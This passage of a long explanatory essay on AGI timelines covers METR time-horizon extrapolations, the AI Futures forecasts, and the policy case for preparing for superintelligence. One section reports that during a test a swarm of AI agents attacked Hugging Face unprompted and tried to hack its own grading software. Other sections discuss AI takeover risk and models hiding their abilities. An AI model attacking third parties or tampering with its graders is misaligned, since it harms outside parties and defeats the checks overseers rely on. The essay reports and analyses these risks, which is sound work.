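The horizon depends heavily on the choice of 50%. In February 2026, METR first estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 14.5 hours at 50% success and only 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. Those two figures imply that $b$ is about 0.53. On the same curve, the horizon at 90% success would be about 14 minutes, although a curve with so few parameters may fit badly at high success rates.

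METR soon lowered the 50% estimate to about 12 hours. In a March post on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) explains that fixing a statistical mistake reduced the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR also warns that the results depend more on choices in the analysis as models come closer to completing all the tasks.

The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 is only a rough estimate. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. She explains that the tests include few very long tasks and that METR has often had to guess how long those would take people.

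Growth rates are more reliable than individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. ErnestScribbler found that a plausible systematic error in those times could multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3, and that counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

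This makes sense because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount moves the line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, METR might have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, who would finish them sooner. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

### Extending the line to a working year

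If a horizon starts at $H_0$ and doubles every $d$ months, then after $t$ months it is

$$H(t)=H_0\times 2^{t/d}$$

Suppose we want to know when a model will have an even chance of completing a task that takes a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 with a horizon of about 12 hours. The horizon has to grow by a factor of 2,000/12, or about 167, which takes $\log_2 167\approx 7.4$ doublings.

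The date depends on how long each doubling takes. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025 and 89 days for the period since 2024. The table adds an intermediate value of 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. Its last column starts from 1 hour 3 minutes, METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6 at 80% success, so it requires 10.9 doublings.

| Doubling time | One working year at 50% success | One working year at 80% success |
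|---|---|---|
| 89 days | November 2027 | October 2028 |
| 3.6 months | April 2028 | May 2029 |
| 7 months | May 2030 | June 2032 |

(METR rounds 196 days up to seven months. The unrounded figure gives January 2030 at 50% success.)

Requiring 80% success delays the date by about ten months on the fastest trend and two years on the slowest, assuming that both horizons double at the same rate. Uncertainty about the starting point matters less than uncertainty about the doubling time. With an 89-day doubling time, Cotra's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 gives dates from April 2027 to March 2028. Changing the doubling time from 89 days to seven months delays the date by two and a half years.

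Starting the projection from a newer measurement hardly changes the result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours in tests from March 2026. That leaves at most seven doublings to reach a working year, which the fastest trend again puts in late 2027. METR considers figures above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks, so it can't say how far the model's horizon exceeds that. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

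### What the extrapolation assumes

The calculation assumes a constant doubling time, so the forecaster has to decide which part of the record to use. Under Farmer and Lafond's formula, longer records give smaller errors. As a rough guide, a four-year forecast based on two years of data has a typical error about 40% larger than one based on seven years. But this holds only if the rate was the same throughout. If AI companies found a faster way to improve their models in 2024, the data from earlier years reflect a slower rate that no longer applies.

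In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra had to choose between extrapolating the long-run trend and a faster one. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours in case the faster trend was real. By March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

Another assumption is that the trend continues far beyond the range of the tests. METR (2026), in its February progress report, says that most of the tasks behind the original trend took people eight hours or less. A 2,000-hour task is 250 times as long as an eight-hour one. It might require only more of the same skills, so that a model that can keep track of a week's work can learn to keep track of a year's. Or it might require something that short tasks don't test, such as noticing in June that a decision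 made in January was wrong.

The trend might also be specific to software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that horizons for tasks that require a model to look at a screen and operate a computer were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but grew about as fast. That gap equals five to seven doublings, or roughly three to four years at seven months per doubling. Self-driving cars improved more slowly. A forecast for programming therefore can't simply be applied to driving or nursing.

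Even for software, critics argue that the benchmark trend greatly overstates what AI does in real research work. The technology writer Ramez Naam makes this case in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

Finally, the practical meaning of a horizon of one working year has to be decided. A company might get enormous value from a system that succeeds half the time if it can check the results easily, but almost none if each failure wastes a year. Extrapolation gives a date for reaching a measured level of performance, but forecasting AGI also requires an argument about which level is enough.

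### Cotra's biological anchors

Forecasters have built more elaborate models to supply that argument. The most influential early one was in Cotra's 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. TAI, or transformative AI, is AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra asked how much compute it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, and when someone would be able and willing to pay for it.

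She used biology to estimate the first quantity. Her lowest estimate was the number of calculations a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, about $10^{24}$. Her highest was the number performed by all the nervous systems in the history of evolution, about $10^{41}$. She gave most weight to estimates in between, which assumed a neural network roughly the size of a brain and varied how much experience it needed to learn from.

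Cotra then projected three trends: better algorithms would reduce the requirement, chips would get cheaper, and companies would spend more. For each year she calculated the probability that the largest affordable training run would meet the requirement. Her median date was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

The trends in this model matter less than the biological comparison. The lowest and highest estimates differ by a factor of $10^{17}$. The dates they imply are 17 years apart if effective compute grows tenfold every year, and 51 years apart if it grows tenfold every three years. Cotra dealt with this openly by spreading her probability across the estimates. But she could not determine from any trend which estimate was right, or whether compute was what AI lacked.

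### From AI 2027 to the AI Futures Model

*AI 2027* based its forecast on time horizons rather than comparisons with the brain. It first forecast a narrower milestone, an AI that could do the work of a company's best programmers faster and more cheaply. One method extended METR's trend to the time horizon the forecasters thought such an AI would need. Another estimated when AI would match experts on a set of research tasks, then added time for the differences between those tasks and real engineering. The forecasters assumed that recursive self-improvement would speed up progress after this milestone.

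They also considered the possibility that doublings would get faster. Someone who can plan a five-year project may need few new skills to plan a ten-year one, so later doublings could be easier than earlier ones. In one version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes $d$ months, then $n$ doublings take

$$d\left(1+0.9+0.9^2+\cdots+0.9^{n-1}\right)=10d\left(1-0.9^n\right)$$

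The total never exceeds $10d$, however many doublings there are. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months, the horizon reaches a working year about 19 months after February 2026 instead of 27, and grows without limit within three years. No real machine's horizon will become infinite, but the formula shows that a small assumption about a curve's shape can matter more than years of data.

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, released a new model in December 2025. In its three stages, AI first automates coding, then automates "research taste" (the ability to choose promising experiments and learn from them), and finally improves itself until it reaches superintelligence. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model had, largely because the organisation now expected AI to speed up research less before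 that point.

The new model also needed a link between a trend and its milestone, an Automated Coder, defined as an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model originally used time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged that this method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon would be long enough, or whether any would be, and people disagree strongly about how much the horizon's doublings will speed up.

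In August they therefore added a method based on coding uplift, meaning how many times as fast engineers at the leading companies work with AI. They extrapolate the uplift minus one, because an uplift of one means that AI makes no difference. If engineers now work 1.5 times as fast and the excess of 0.5 doubles three times, they will work five times as fast. Coding uplift is closer to the milestone, but it is difficult to measure. They also tried extrapolating AI companies' revenue.

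The forecasts have changed considerably within a year. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, he gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. This is a later milestone, reached roughly when a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI.

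### The forecasts of November 2026

METR published a study of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and thought that AI itself was responsible for most of it.

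Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a substantial, deliberate slowdown in development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In his widely read AI blog, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Lifland as saying that his own median for the superhuman researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027.

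They used several methods, which gave these dates for a superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up from each point on the Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
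| Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving AI | During 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the AI Futures Model that match METR's findings | February 2027 |

The last method runs the AI Futures Model many times with different assumptions, producing a different future each time. Lifland and colleagues read METR's study as showing that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its historical rate, and they discarded the runs that did not match this. The median of the remaining runs is February 2027. When they also required the runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026, the median moved later.

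Even under Kokotajlo's assumptions, the most aggressive the group used, the model's probability of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4%. The model therefore probably contained an error, and filtering its runs doesn't fix it. The remaining runs have unusually rapid early progress, possibly for reasons that don't apply to Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error but reached no strong conclusions. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and said the modelling might contain mistakes, though probably none that would change the main result.

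The agreement among the methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, because several depend on METR's study, on Anthropic's own data or on staff judging their own productivity, so one error could move many of the dates together. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up at Anthropic of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If that share applies on a logarithmic scale, a total speed-up of 2 times implies that AI contributed a factor of $2^{0.8}\approx1.7$, the figure Lifland and colleagues used, but a total of 1.3 implies only about 1.2.

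Outsiders can't easily check which is closer. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. METR added that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

The forecasters' earlier predictions erred in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had been slower than their scenario, at about 65% of the predicted pace and later about 75%. Their newer model then underestimated how much AI would speed up research. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and warns that when growth is exponential, small differences in acceleration can change the date by a lot.

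Getting from there to superintelligence depends on recursive self-improvement. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asks whether each round of self-improvement would improve AI enough to keep progress accelerating with a fixed supply of chips. If not, progress would slow after the first burst.

Davidson now thinks full automation of AI research is much closer than he had believed, but he has changed his mind less about the loop. A doubling of speed at Anthropic is evidence against the view that a shortage of compute would already prevent faster progress. Compute could still become the limit later, when AI researchers have far more ideas than they have chips to test. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, and AI researchers couldn't discover or use those without more compute.

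All the AI Futures dates are conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown. Lifland and colleagues want such a slowdown, and if it happens, nobody will be able to score their forecasts.

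## The case for preparing for superintelligence without knowing its date

Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades of gradual change. A government may have to act before anyone knows who is right, because some preparations take years. If being unprepared for superintelligence would also be very harmful, even a modest chance that it comes early may be reason enough to start now.

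### Russell's reply to people who find the subject premature

Stuart Russell gave a well-known version of this argument in *Human Compatible* (2019). He says that when to worry about a danger depends on how long a solution will take, as well as on when the danger will arrive. If astronomers found an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, he argues, people would start working on a way to stop it well before 2068.

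Russell also answered Andrew Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars. He thinks a better comparison is a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people will breathe there. Companies are already spending heavily to build general AI, so he finds it odd to call the consequences of success too remote to study.

The asteroid comparison assumes that people know a collision is coming, when it will happen and roughly what to build. Russell's other comparison, an email from aliens who say they will arrive in 30 to 50 years, drops the exact date but still assumes the aliens are coming. Persuading someone who doubts that anyone will ever build superintelligence requires an estimate of how likely it is.

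### A worked example

Suppose a government is considering a programme to test the most powerful AI systems and shut down dangerous ones. It would take eight years to set up and cost $10 billion a year for as long as it ran. Officials can start now or wait five years.

Starting now makes a difference only if superintelligence arrives in years 9 to 13. Before then, neither version of the programme would be ready, and afterwards both would be. Let $p$ be the probability of arrival in that window, $D$ the loss from an unprepared arrival, $e$ the fraction of the loss that the programme would prevent, and $C$ the extra cost of starting early. Starting now is worthwhile if

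$$p\times e\times D>C$$

Say the officials spread a 50% chance of arrival evenly over the next 50 years, so the chance is 1% in each year and $p$, the chance in the five-year window, is 5%. They expect a loss of $10 trillion and think the programme would prevent a fifth of it. The expected saving is 0.05 × 0.2 × $10 trillion, or $100 billion. The extra cost is five years of spending, or $50 billion, so they should start now, even though they think there is a 95% chance that the early start will make no difference. They should wait only if $p$ is below 2.5%.

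| Changed assumption | Expected saving | Extra cost | Start now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 billion | $50 billion | Yes |
| 1% chance of arrival in the window | $20 billion | $50 billion | No |
| Loss of $2 trillion | $20 billion | $50 billion | No |
| Programme prevents 4% of the loss | $20 billion | $50 billion | No |
| Programme costs $30 billion a year | $100 billion | $150 billion | No |
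| No chance of arrival for 20 years, then 1% a year | $0 | $50 billion | No |
| The same, but the programme takes 18 years to set up | $60 billion | $50 billion | Yes |
| Arrival certain within eight years | $0 | $50 billion | No |

(Discounting future money at 3% a year would shrink the saving in the first row to about $72 billion, which is still more than the cost.)

Officials may learn more by waiting, but they can still cancel the programme after it has begun. If they discover in five years that it is pointless, starting early will have wasted at most $50 billion.

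The last row covers the case where superintelligence arrives too soon for a slow programme to help. This case is easy to overlook because people usually object that superintelligence is too far away to prepare for. Someone who expects it within two years should look for measures that take months, or for ways to delay superintelligence until slower measures are ready.

Laws take a long time to prepare. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024, with many of its obligations taking effect later. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree.

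The fraction $e$ is the hardest number to justify, because nobody knows how much preparation helps against a machine that doesn't exist yet. It probably also changes over time, because early work may address the wrong kind of system.

### Amodei on slowing the pace

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models."

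Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that in July, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to, and had also tried to hack the software that graded them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

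Amodei saw little sense in slowing down in 2023 because he didn't think anyone could have used the extra time well. The models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so studying their risks was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. In the example's terms, he thinks $e$ was tiny in 2023 and is large today. This is a good reason not to start every kind of preparation as early as possible, but it applies less to laws, which take years regardless of what the models can do.

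Under Amodei's three-step plan, outside evaluators would work inside each leading company with access similar to an employee's, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that included speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

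Amodei has a large financial interest in the outcome. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that some readers dismissed his essay as marketing for the sale, while others thought it far too weak. Shared limits on the speed of development could also protect the companies that are ahead when the limits begin, and Amodei says developers could gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

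Dario Amodei says AI can be built safely and promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes AI can be built safely or how he would discover that he was wrong, a criticism that doesn't depend on motives. Mowshowitz also says that companies, to protect trade secrets, have not given the evaluators all the access they promised.

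### Christiano on the next three years

Paul Christiano helped invent the training method that made ChatGPT possible, and later headed safety at the US government's main AI agency, which he still advises. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on the committee that oversees safety at OpenAI, though he says he speaks only for himself. He also leads the Alignment Research Center, which works on a backup plan in case present methods of controlling AI fail, so greater concern about control could benefit his organisation. The slowdown he calls for would hurt OpenAI, at least in the short run.

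He gave three public lectures in November 2026, which Christiano and Wiblin (2026) published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. He opened by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" before the end of 2029. By this he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and people could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. He would put the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could.

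Christiano admits that he has no quantitative model and no reference class, and that any number is subjective opinion. Narayanan and Kapoor say the same about such estimates and conclude that governments should not base policy on them, while Christiano concludes that the danger is serious enough to act on anyway. Which conclusion is right depends on how drastic the policy is, because a government needs less certainty to hire inspectors than to shut down an industry.

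Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano as giving "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. Christiano put the risk of losing control during that year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". If the chance of arrival stayed at a third every year, there would be a 96% chance of superintelligence arriving before an eight-year programme was ready. This helps explain why he wants developers to slow down, not just prepare faster.

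Christiano argues that waiting until the danger is obvious and then stopping may not work. If a company built a very powerful system and delayed using it, someone could steal the system or the methods behind it. The company would then be racing the thieves and would find it hard to keep waiting. Security therefore has to be in place before the system is built, and it takes time to develop.

He doesn't expect progress to slow by itself. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes him as seeing "really no evidence" of a slowdown in the next four years. A lack of evidence for a slowdown is weaker than evidence against one, especially when compute is becoming so expensive. But anyone who relies on a slowdown for time to prepare should explain why they expect it.

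### Wang on the arrival of superintelligence

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on X on 22 November 2026, "Superintelligence is arriving." He was reacting to a claim by a mathematician at Anthropic that he had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

In *Superintelligence is arriving*, Raj (2026) reports that Wang thinks AI research is much less intellectually demanding than the Riemann hypothesis, so models will be intelligent enough to automate that research and improve themselves. For other fields, Wang thinks they still lack "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". He rejects the idea that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only question is how to build it safely, and writes, "We should not be okay with a ‘handover’ of society to AI."

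Wang's conclusion about other fields is weaker than his evidence about mathematics. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, but a new drug needs trials in patients, however clever its designer. Experiments might therefore take up most of the time that remains. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept nearly everything Wang says about intelligence and still expect slow change. Even the proof was in some dispute when Wang wrote. Raj reported on 23 November that mathematicians were still scrutinising it, though the philosopher Dan Williams had written that it had already been independently verified.

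Meta is competing to build the technology Wang warns about, and Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* points out that the company is behind its rivals. Meta could gain if a slowdown held back the leaders, or if investors came to believe that superintelligence was near. Common Dreams quotes Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, who noted that Wang neither promised that Meta would slow down nor asked governments to intervene.

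### Williams on direction and speed

Williams describes himself as a "responsible" sceptic about superintelligence. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), he divides the view he doubts into three claims: that AI will soon automate most of the work of improving AI, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world soon after it arrives. Each claim covers the direction of AI progress as well as its speed and extent.

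He says sceptics have good reasons to doubt the predicted speed. The change would be the largest and fastest in human history, and such claims need unusually strong evidence. But he thinks the best sceptical arguments show at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence weaker and more uneven, and the transformation more gradual. None of these arguments is decisive, and they aren't objections to the predicted direction of change.

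Part of this conclusion follows from how Williams chooses the sceptics. For him, a responsible sceptic neither confidently predicts that present methods are about to stop working nor assumes that machines could never reproduce human abilities. This excludes anyone who disputes the direction on those grounds. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, whom Common Dreams also quotes, says, "There is no risk superintelligence is coming." Williams can reasonably answer that AI's recent progress makes flat denial hard to defend, but then his argument depends more on that progress than on any agreement among sceptics.

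Some of the sceptics he respects dispute more than the speed of progress. He names Narayanan, who, with Kapoor, expects people to stay in charge of much more capable AI. Whether they agree about the direction of progress depends on whether that means towards more capable machines or towards machines that people can't control. The first is a fairly safe prediction, but most of the loss in the decision argument comes from the second.

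Planning also depends on the speed and scale of AI progress, not just its direction. Doubts about speed lower $p$, the chance that superintelligence arrives in the years when an early start would help. Doubts about scale lower $D$, the loss if it does. In the example, reducing either to a fifth of its original value reverses the decision. Williams's point matters most for the risk of waste. If AI is heading towards superintelligence slowly, work done today may be early but is less likely to be useless.

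### Small probabilities of enormous losses

If the possible loss has no upper limit, the argument seems to justify almost anything. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary stranger who asks for your wallet and promises a huge reward in return. However little you trust him, he can always promise a reward big enough to make the bet look worthwhile.

The same thing happens if the loss in the example is human extinction. Valuing eight billion lives at only $1 million each makes $D$ equal to $8,000 trillion, and an early start is then worth its cost if the chance of arrival in the window is above about 1 in 32,000. Nobody can tell a probability of 1 in 32,000 from one of 1 in 3 million from the evidence. The same arithmetic can support the opposite policy, since there may be a 1 in 32,000 chance that a powerful agency for controlling AI would help a dictator take over permanently.

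So the argument is only useful if there is some evidence for the probability and people apply the same standard to the dangers of acting. It may meet those conditions. Christiano's 10% is far from tiny, and even the simple model that assumes almost no knowledge of AI gave roughly a 1% to 12% chance that AGI would arrive within ten years. People can dispute those figures as badly supported, but that is a different objection from Pascal's mugging.

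### The cost of restrictions if the forecast is wrong

Starting early costs little in the example because it involves hiring inspectors and building laboratories. Slowing AI itself could cost far more. If a slowdown prevented the same fifth of a $10 trillion loss but also gave up $1 trillion in benefits from AI, the break-even probability would rise from 2.5% to 50%. A modest probability of disaster can therefore justify preparation without justifying a pause. Advocates of a pause have to show that disaster is more likely, that the loss would be larger or that a pause would cost less.

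Amodei gives a personal reason to take the harm of delay seriously. His father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. If he is right, more people would die because of a needless delay, although a disaster could delay those cures for much longer.

Preparation also carries political risks. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that controls designed for superintelligence would concentrate power, and Amodei fears that China would overtake the United States. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is large enough to make that risk manageable. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that goes much further than Amodei wants. It would ban superintelligence and would pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist.

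In a November post on forecasts, Mowshowitz sensibly says that any plan should work whether or not superintelligence arrives in 2027. This favours restrictions that expire unless lawmakers renew them, because a government that has overestimated the danger can then let them lapse.

### What false alarms do to trust

People who hear repeated warnings of disaster may stop listening before a real disaster comes. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It released the model that November, saying it had found no strong evidence of misuse so far. Critics of the industry have cited the episode ever since as an example of hype. A pause in 2023 might likewise have used up public patience at a time when, in Amodei's view, researchers could have learned little.

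Even well-calibrated warnings produce many false alarms. If Christiano's 10% is right, there is a 90% chance that nobody loses control of AI in the year after his interview. A quiet year would be only weak evidence against him, though many people would take it as proof that he was wrong. Saying nothing until disaster is likely would avoid that embarrassment but leave no time to prepare.

People who give warnings can reduce the damage by stating a probability and a date, and by saying in advance what would change their minds. They can also put more emphasis on measures that would be worth having even if superintelligence never comes, such as secure laboratories, which protect a company's secrets from thieves.

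### Attempts to reconcile the two camps

Researchers have tried for years to find policies that people could support whatever they think about superintelligence. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that it was a mistake to divide into separate camps for present and future problems. Decisions about today's systems influence what people build and regulate later, and both camps need reliable systems that people can understand.

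In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone objected that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" combine four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how far in the future its effects lie, how certain those effects are and how extreme they might be. The answer to one doesn't settle the others. For example, a government could use today's face-recognition software to entrench a dictatorship, an extreme harm that might last for generations, so even someone who refuses to discuss superintelligence has reason to study that risk.

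Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas took a more political approach in *Bridging the gap* (2021). They borrowed the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same rule for different reasons. One person might want outside audits to catch racial bias, while another might want them to catch a model that hides its abilities, and both can vote for audits. The agreement is useful until money runs short and they have to decide what the auditors should look for first.

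The clearest recent attempt came from the two groups whose forecasts differ most. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* appeared in November 2025, with authors of both works as signatories. As Kapoor (2025) and his co-authors saw it, AI would remain a normal technology until someone built a strong form of AGI, and even without AGI its economic impact would match the internet's. They thought models would probably reach top scores on most existing benchmarks by 2028 but could still fail at routine work in 2029. They also agreed that nobody had solved the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend, so training alone could not make it safe. Both sides accepted these measures:

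- Developers should disclose more about their systems, and independent auditors should check them.
- Governments should build the capacity to track AI progress.
- Nobody should give AI autonomous control of critical systems.
- Nobody should let AI improve itself without monitoring.
- Governments should help beneficial uses of AI to spread through the economy.

This list gives governments a reason to monitor the most powerful developers, which the 2016 White House report on AI does not. People who expect decades of ordinary progress accepted the list.

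The two sides disagree about dates and restrictions. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues wanted an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, and they had already said in their guide that a middle ground was hard to find.

People who agree on the need for monitoring may also disagree about how to respond to what it finds. Lifland and colleagues saw METR's report on Anthropic as a reason to stop. Someone who expects bottlenecks outside the laboratory to keep the effects slow could respond to the same report by asking only for more monitoring.

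## Whether the line between narrow and general AI still divides real systems

Authors who say they will write only about narrow AI usually want to cover the AI that people already use. In 2016, narrow AI and the AI in use were nearly the same. As of late 2026, many systems in use run on general-purpose models, which are clearly not narrow and may or may not be AGI.

### What one model can do

No user instruction can make Stockfish predict a protein's structure or AlphaFold play chess, because engineers built each system around one kind of input and one kind of output.

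Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, takes in text and images and produces text. Text output covers a lot of work, since computer programs, mathematical proofs and the commands that operate a computer are all text. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Anthropic's own scores for the model as 69.9% on a test of software engineering, 89.3% on a test of operating a computer, and 74.2% on a set of very hard exam questions. Companies tend to pick tests that flatter their products, but a model that scored half as well on these tests would still not be narrow.

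Narrow systems remain common. A bank's fraud detector and AlphaFold each do one job. Companies also sell models for single fields, such as GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI offers only to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. But a specialised product can run on a general model. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes Astra for Law as a version of OpenAI's general model GPT-6.2 Astra, configured for lawyers. Anyone writing only about narrow AI would have to decide whether to include it.

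### Levels of AGI

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and her colleagues at Google proposed sorting systems by both how well they perform and how many tasks they can do. In *What is AI superintelligence?* (2024), Salim considers this the most useful way to think about kinds of AI. The examples below are mostly Morris's and reflect the state of AI in 2023.

| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
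|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | None | A calculator | Mechanical Turk, an Amazon service that passes tasks to people |
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | A program from about 1970 that moved imaginary blocks | ChatGPT |
| Competent | As good as 50% of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| Expert | As good as 90% | Grammarly | None |
| Virtuoso | As good as 99% | Deep Blue | None |
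| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

AlphaFold is narrow and superhuman, while the ChatGPT of 2023 was general and not especially good at most things. A book limited to narrow AI can therefore still include powerful or unsafe systems.

Systems can be hard to place in the table. Salim gives the example of DALL-E, an image generator. It might count as a virtuoso, because it makes pictures that 99% of people could not, or as emerging, because it draws people with deformed hands. Morris and her colleagues wanted a general system to reach a level on most cognitive tasks, but they did not list the tasks. They also kept a version of the old line between narrow and general AI, since every system still has to go in one column or the other.

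### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems on ten abilities, chosen using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from decades of tests on people. Each ability contributes up to 10% of the total, and an AI that scored 100% would be AGI.

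| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

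The separate scores are more informative than the total. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories, which roughly means that it could not keep learning from its work as a new employee does. Developers partly make up for this by saving notes for a model to read later.

The total depends on the choice to weight all the abilities equally. A model with full marks for everything except storing memories would score 90%, but a firm might find it much less useful than that suggests, because it would retain nothing from one day to the next. The score also covers only digital work, so an AI with 100% might still be unable to bathe a patient. As *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes, Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory domains from the list of human abilities they started with.

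The scale also caps each ability at 10%. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025, so a model that solved the most famous open problem in mathematics couldn't score any higher in that subject. The scale measures how much of an educated adult's range an AI covers, not how far it exceeds that adult.

### The European Union's legal category

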